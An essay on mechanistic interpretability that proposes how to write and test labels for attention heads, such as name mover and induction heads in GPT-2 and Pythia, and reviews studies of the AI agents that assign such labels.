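Other researchers can test a label for a head, a neuron or some smaller part only if they know what it means. "Name mover head" is hard to test on its own because it doesn't specify a model, a set of prompts, a rule for where the head attends or a way of measuring its contribution.

### What a full label states

Seven items remove most of the ambiguity:

| Item | What to write down |
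|---|---|
| Model and component | The exact model and the individual head or neuron |
| Inputs | The kind of text, and the token position where the component acts |
| Attention rule | What makes the head attend to one token over another (for a neuron, what activates it) |
| Output | What the component adds to the residual stream, or which logits it raises and lowers |
| Effect and score | The size and sign of the effect on the task, and the score that measures it |
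| Intervention and baseline | What the researcher changed, and what replaced the component's output |
| Range | The prompts, texts and models checked, including those where the description failed |

A label's short description consists of the attention rule and the output. An intrinsic label must state at least one of these. It doesn't need to state an effect on a score, because the effect varies between tasks. A task-relative label must state the effect, the score, the intervention and the baseline.

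For heads 9.9 and 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, two familiar labels from the IOI circuit would become four:

- "Name mover", task-relative: On IOI prompts, where one of two names occurs twice, head 9.9 attends from the last token mainly to the name that occurs once and raises its logit. Its direct effect on the logit difference is positive, compared with its output on prompts with three different names. The evidence covers fifteen templates, each in two name orders.
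- "Name mover", intrinsic: When head 9.9 attends to a name, it raises that name's logit. Nobody has found a short rule for where it attends. The evidence is a calculation from the head's output weights, and the head also copies some things that aren't names, such as the capital letters in acronyms.
- "Negative name mover", task-relative: On the same IOI prompts and with the same baseline, head 10.7 attends from the last token mainly to the name that occurs once and lowers its logit. Its direct effect on the logit difference is negative.
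- "Negative name mover", intrinsic: When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its logit, and often the logits of related words. On web text, this accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on predictions, but only if one takes the strength of its attention as given.

The intrinsic label for head 9.9 clearly lacks an attention rule, which the two-word name hides. The intrinsic label for head 10.7 omits the word "negative", because lowering a token's logit can help or hurt depending on whether that token is the right answer. The task-relative labels should also give the size of each effect, since the sign alone doesn't show whether the head matters much.

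Stating the intervention in a label can prevent some disputes. *Attention Head Labels*, an undated set of web notes, concludes from self-repair that the name movers hold their role only while the backup heads are idle. But the backups also contribute in the intact model. Most of the disagreement goes away if the label specifies the name movers' direct effect on the logits, which is large, rather than the effect of removing all three, which is small.

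A group label may not fit every head in the group, so it also helps to name the individual head. Earlier researchers studied a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box, and labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues examined each of these heads on 500 prompts and found several that don't clearly do this.

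### An order for the tests

The following sequence is a proposal that combines methods from separate studies. None of those studies ran all six tests on one head.

| Test | Claim it bears on | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the weights | Intrinsic | The attention rule or the output rule is wrong, depending on which one failed |
| 2. Sample ordinary text, including places where the head is weakly active | Typical behaviour, and exceptions to an intrinsic label | The head does other things, or the label needs a narrower range |
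| 3. Measure how much of the head's effect the description preserves | Typical behaviour | The description may be true but leaves out much of what the head does |
| 4. Predict the head's behaviour and the sign of its contribution on a new task | Intrinsic | The rule is wrong if attention or output differs from the prediction; if only the sign differs, other components may be responsible |
| 5. Compare with prompts where the task is absent | Task-relative | The contribution isn't specific to the task |
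| 6. Vary the cut-offs and samples | All of them | The label depends on a choice that it should state |

The test of the weights comes first because it covers the whole vocabulary and so avoids the bias of the task prompts. The prediction comes fourth because the earlier tests will often change the label's wording. The researcher should write down the final wording before seeing the new task, because a successful prediction shows very little if they can still adjust the label afterward.

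### Weights and ordinary text

A head's QK and OV circuits need separate tests. If only one fits the label, as with head 9.9, the researcher can narrow the label to that circuit rather than abandon it.

Calculations from the weights use simplified inputs, so they need a comparison with real cases, as McDougall's team made for head 10.7.

When sampling ordinary text, one could rank token positions by how much the head writes there and take equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. If a head does several jobs, the strongest examples can all come from one of them. Weaker examples also test whether the label is right about when the head should write little. If a supposed name mover writes a moderate amount in a passage of computer code with no names, the label is incomplete.

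The sample has to be large enough to contain the exceptions. If a description fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random cases is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A description that fails on 5% of inputs has about a 5% chance of succeeding on 60 random inputs in a row ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$). Sixty successes in a row are therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but similar evidence that it is below 1% takes about 300. A random sample will contain few sentences like IOI prompts, so it can't replace a test on the task itself.

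Fewer cases are enough to expose a label that fails often. Haklay and colleagues measured 42% for the "previous token" head in Pythia-160M, using 150 passages. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to reject the claim that the head nearly always attends most to the preceding token.

The third test measures how much the description leaves out. As with copy suppression, the result depends on which parts of the head's real behaviour the researcher keeps, so the label should name those parts. It should also give the result of the same procedure on other heads, for comparison.

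### Predicting behaviour on a new task

Suppose a researcher has labelled head 10.7 on web text and wants to test the label on the Colored Objects task, where the model has to name the colour of an object. The label implies that the head will lower the logit of whichever colour the earlier layers favour. The head's direct contribution to the right colour's logit lead over a wrong colour should therefore be positive when the earlier layers favour the wrong colour and negative when they favour the right one.

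The researcher can record a prediction for each prompt before looking at the head. These predictions need to be more accurate than always guessing the more common sign. If the head's contribution is negative on 70% of prompts, always guessing "negative" is right 70% of the time and requires no knowledge of copy suppression. Predicting attention and output separately shows where an error comes from, because later components can reverse the head's total effect even if the head follows its own rule.

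The new task should also distinguish the label from the simplest alternative explanation. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, one head directed 0.76 of its attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. But that word always came immediately before the ambiguous word, so a previous token head would have behaved the same way.

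They therefore measured how much each head attends to preceding words in general. They also inserted a phrase after the clue, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and used verbs as clues instead of adjectives, as in "polished the case" and "filed the case". The candidate heads in the 14-million-parameter model were sensitive to these changes, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to the clue.

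Rivière and Trott also ablated the candidate heads. This harmed performance more clearly in the smaller model, even though its attention patterns had generalised less. A small model has fewer other heads that can compensate for the loss, so a large ablation effect is poor evidence for a broad label.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A label can also predict what a head's output will do in a different prompt. If a head's output makes the model add, then inserting that output into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

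The best example is a set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to about 15% of its original value. The drop was no more than 0.486 for any other type of question. A simple classifier could also read task information from the heads' outputs. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, 0.0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Many researchers would be willing to call 0.0 a time-arithmetic head on this evidence.

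Quirke then took the head's output from an addition prompt and inserted it into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but inserting an output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The effect was not specific to addition, because the insertion made several plausible answers more likely, including ones of the wrong kind.

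Without the second subtraction prompt, the experiment would have supported the wrong label. Quirke also recommends a control in which both prompts have the same answer but require different operations, in case the head carries the answer itself. Passing requires a change in the model's preferred answer, not just a small change in probability.

None of the heads that Quirke tested passed, but the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The method can detect some transferable states, since it recovered known function vectors when the receiving prompt left the task open. In a small model trained for the purpose, it also found a state that could override the requested operation, but in only one of three training runs.

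The insertion test is demanding, because a head may help the model add without being able to override a prompt that clearly asks for subtraction. Failure is therefore good evidence against a label like "selects the operation", but much weaker evidence against one like "attends to the numbers in the question". The insertion can also succeed even if the output label doesn't hold on every input, because it tests only a few pairs of prompts.

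### Prompts without the task

A head that contributes to a task may make the same contribution on almost any prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* checks this for the IOI circuit by comparing ordinary IOI prompts with similar prompts in which no name occurs twice. Its method works backwards from a head, dividing the credit for that head's output among the components that supplied its inputs. The table gives the average share of that credit for some earlier heads.

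| Earlier head and its label | Heads it feeds | Share on IOI prompts | Share with no repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | S-inhibition | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5, induction | S-inhibition | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.10, duplicate token | S-inhibition | 12.09% | 9.08% |
| 0.1, duplicate token | S-inhibition | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | Name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| 4.11, previous token | Induction | 2.92% | 0.46% |

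Head 3.0's share falls almost to zero when there is no duplicate to detect, as one would expect of a duplicate token head. Head 0.1 has the same label, but its share rises. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because these are shares of a total and some have to rise when others fall. Even so, head 0.1's large share on IOI prompts can't count as evidence that it is signaling a duplicate there.

This doesn't refute the label as a description of attention. Head 0.1 had one of the three highest duplicate token scores on repeated random tokens, so it attends to duplicates when they exist. Evidently it also writes something that reaches the S-inhibition heads when there are no duplicates. *Every Component Is a Lookup* suggests that first-layer heads act like a constant background, because their credit barely depends on whether the task is present.

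Head 4.11 shows why this test bears mainly on task-relative labels. If "previous token head" is an intrinsic label, the head should attend to the preceding token whether or not a name repeats. In a text without repetition, the head contributes less to the induction heads, because they have few earlier matches to use. A test of the task-relative label should therefore look for a drop in that contribution, not for the loss of the attention pattern.

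The method measures how components contributed to the computation that took place, and a head can contribute a lot without being necessary. The method also needs a matching prompt without the task, which isn't always available. The paper had no such control for the greater-than task, where the model continues "17" with a later year.

### Cut-offs and fresh samples

Some studies assign labels by a fixed rule, so the labels are reproducible but depend on the rule's cutoffs. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, calls a head a "cross-modal routing head" if, among other criteria, more than half of its attention goes to the image. This cutoff separates a head at 0.49 from one at 0.51, though the two are practically the same.

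Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which the first five words recur at the end, and the model has to produce the word that followed them the first time. For each head, they averaged the attention from the last position and applied these cut-offs:

- at least 0.20 on the preceding token for a previous token head
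- at least 0.30 on the first token of the sequence for a "sink" head, which is usually a sign of inactivity
- at least 0.15 on the earlier occurrence of the current token for an "induction" head

A head's highest score relative to its cut-off also had to be at least 1.5 times the next highest. Most heads with no dominant pattern counted as "diffuse".

When the researchers repeated the procedure with new words, 77–87% of heads kept their label. This overstates how stable the labels are, because most heads fall into two classes. In the largest model, 67% are sink heads and 27% are diffuse, so two random assignments of labels in those proportions would agree on about 52% of heads.

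Halving or doubling the cut-offs changed 7–35% of the labels. For example, a head that gives 0.22 of its attention to the preceding token is labelled a previous token head at the original cut-off of 0.20 but not at 0.40. The simplest remedy is to publish each head's score, such as the 0.22 here, with its label.

Conclusions about whole groups of heads held up better. The researchers had found that sink heads are less common among the heads shared by the circuits for common and uncommon words than among the other heads. This difference remained statistically significant in all 25 combinations of model and cut-off. Previous token heads stayed overrepresented among the shared heads in all 25, and significantly so in 20. A study can therefore be right about a class of heads even if some of its labels for individual heads are unreliable.

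The word "induction" caused a different problem. The researchers applied it to heads that attend to the earlier occurrence of a token, as duplicate token heads do, whereas the usual rule requires attention to the token *after* it. They point this out and report that the two rules give the same label to 86.9% of heads. But about 27 of the 1,088 heads meet the researchers' rule and 100 meet the usual one. Since most heads meet neither, agreement could be this high even if no head met both. Stating the attention rule in full would prevent this confusion.

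Fresh samples also guard against labels for differences that aren't there. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for separate circuits using words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture. Some connections appeared only in the circuit for one range, and a researcher might naturally have labeled them "rare-word connections" or similar. But only 1–2% of them reappeared in all three repetitions of the search. Adding the connections found for only one range to those shared by all the circuits improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on that range.

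### Labels written by AI agents

Much of this testing is repetitive, and researchers have begun to give it to AI agents. An agent can run more experiments than a person would, but it may have already encountered the published answer.

The agent built by Haklay and colleagues received 20 prompts from a task and a list of the heads involved. It proposed hypotheses for each head and chose its own experiments. Because the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite the IOI circuit from memory, the researchers tested whether the agent was using the experimental results at all. They mixed increasing proportions of shuffled results into the real ones and measured how often the agent's descriptions matched the published labels.

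The match hardly changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Pure noise hurt the agent's performance, so it must have relied partly on the evidence. The experiment can't show whether the agent tolerated so much noise because of memory or because patterns were still visible in the results.

Claude knew the published labels, but neither the agent nor a simpler version that made a single pass through prepared results reproduced them perfectly. The agent usually didn't use the published terms or mention that it recognised the task, so reading its reports would not have revealed that Claude already knew the labels. GPT-5, which judged the matches, could also recall parts of the circuit.

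The difficulty remains even when a model doesn't remember the specific circuit. Claude said it didn't know the published circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it still guessed an outline of the algorithm that resembled the published one. A simple task has only so many sensible solutions, and a capable model can think of them without examining any heads.

The agent's own experiments can also lead it to a label that is too narrow. In one run, the agent tried prompts about companies, reported that head 9.9 failed to activate, and concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and is specialised for human names. But the same head moves capital letters in the acronym circuit, so "specialised for human names" is wrong as a general description. Testing a few altered versions of the original prompts didn't reveal this.

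One way to avoid memorised answers is to use unpublished circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components was known in advance. They left out two IOI circuits because the agents might have memorised them. For each component, the agents had to choose one of five broad tags, such as "aggregator" or "router", and write a description.

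The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right tag 79% of the time. Always choosing the most common tag would have scored 44%. The written descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers also removed the stage in which the agent tests its hypotheses. Tag accuracy fell only from 79% to 73% for the best agent, and it rose slightly for the weakest one. Much of the agents' success therefore came from good first guesses. Newer models will probably guess better, but a higher score wouldn't show that they had tested their hypotheses.

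This was clearest for Claude Code, a general programming agent that the researchers ran without a prescribed procedure. It identified a circuit's overall task as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. In another 12 it only observed the model, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

Skipping causal tests is riskier in ordinary language models, where the activations of many components correlate with the answer without affecting it. Of ten Llama-3-8B components involved in adding three numbers, the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly. The one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one correctly, often mistaking such correlations for causes.

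An agent's label should come with a record of the interventions it ran and the predictions it made before running them. For well-known circuits, researchers could also renumber the heads within each layer, which doesn't change what the model computes. Remembering what head 9.9 does would then help the agent little, although it could still guess which roles the task requires.

### When a short name is enough

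Few people will want to repeat a four-line label every time they mention a head. *Attention Head Labels* reasonably argues that short names are useful for discussing an analysis and deciding what to try next. If someone calls a component a copy head, the obvious experiment is to remove it and see whether copying gets worse. The notes treat such names as hypotheses and distinguish labels for attention patterns from labels for mechanisms, which also need evidence about what the head writes.

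Short names are also fine as reading aids. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, labels a few learned features to help readers follow its tables. It calls these labels "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names, and its argument doesn't depend on the labels being exact. Short names are also fine in a circuit diagram if the caption gives the task and readers only want to know how the model solves it.

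Names that already describe the attention rule, such as "previous token head", need little added except the model, the range of inputs covered, and a number for how often the description holds.

A short name is not enough when someone uses it to predict what a head will do on other inputs, to compare heads in different models, or to decide which heads to remove. Adding the task, as in "name mover (IOI)", is an easy way to remind readers which task the evidence came from. It also allows for a better name later, as when Merullo's team shortened "name mover" to "mover".
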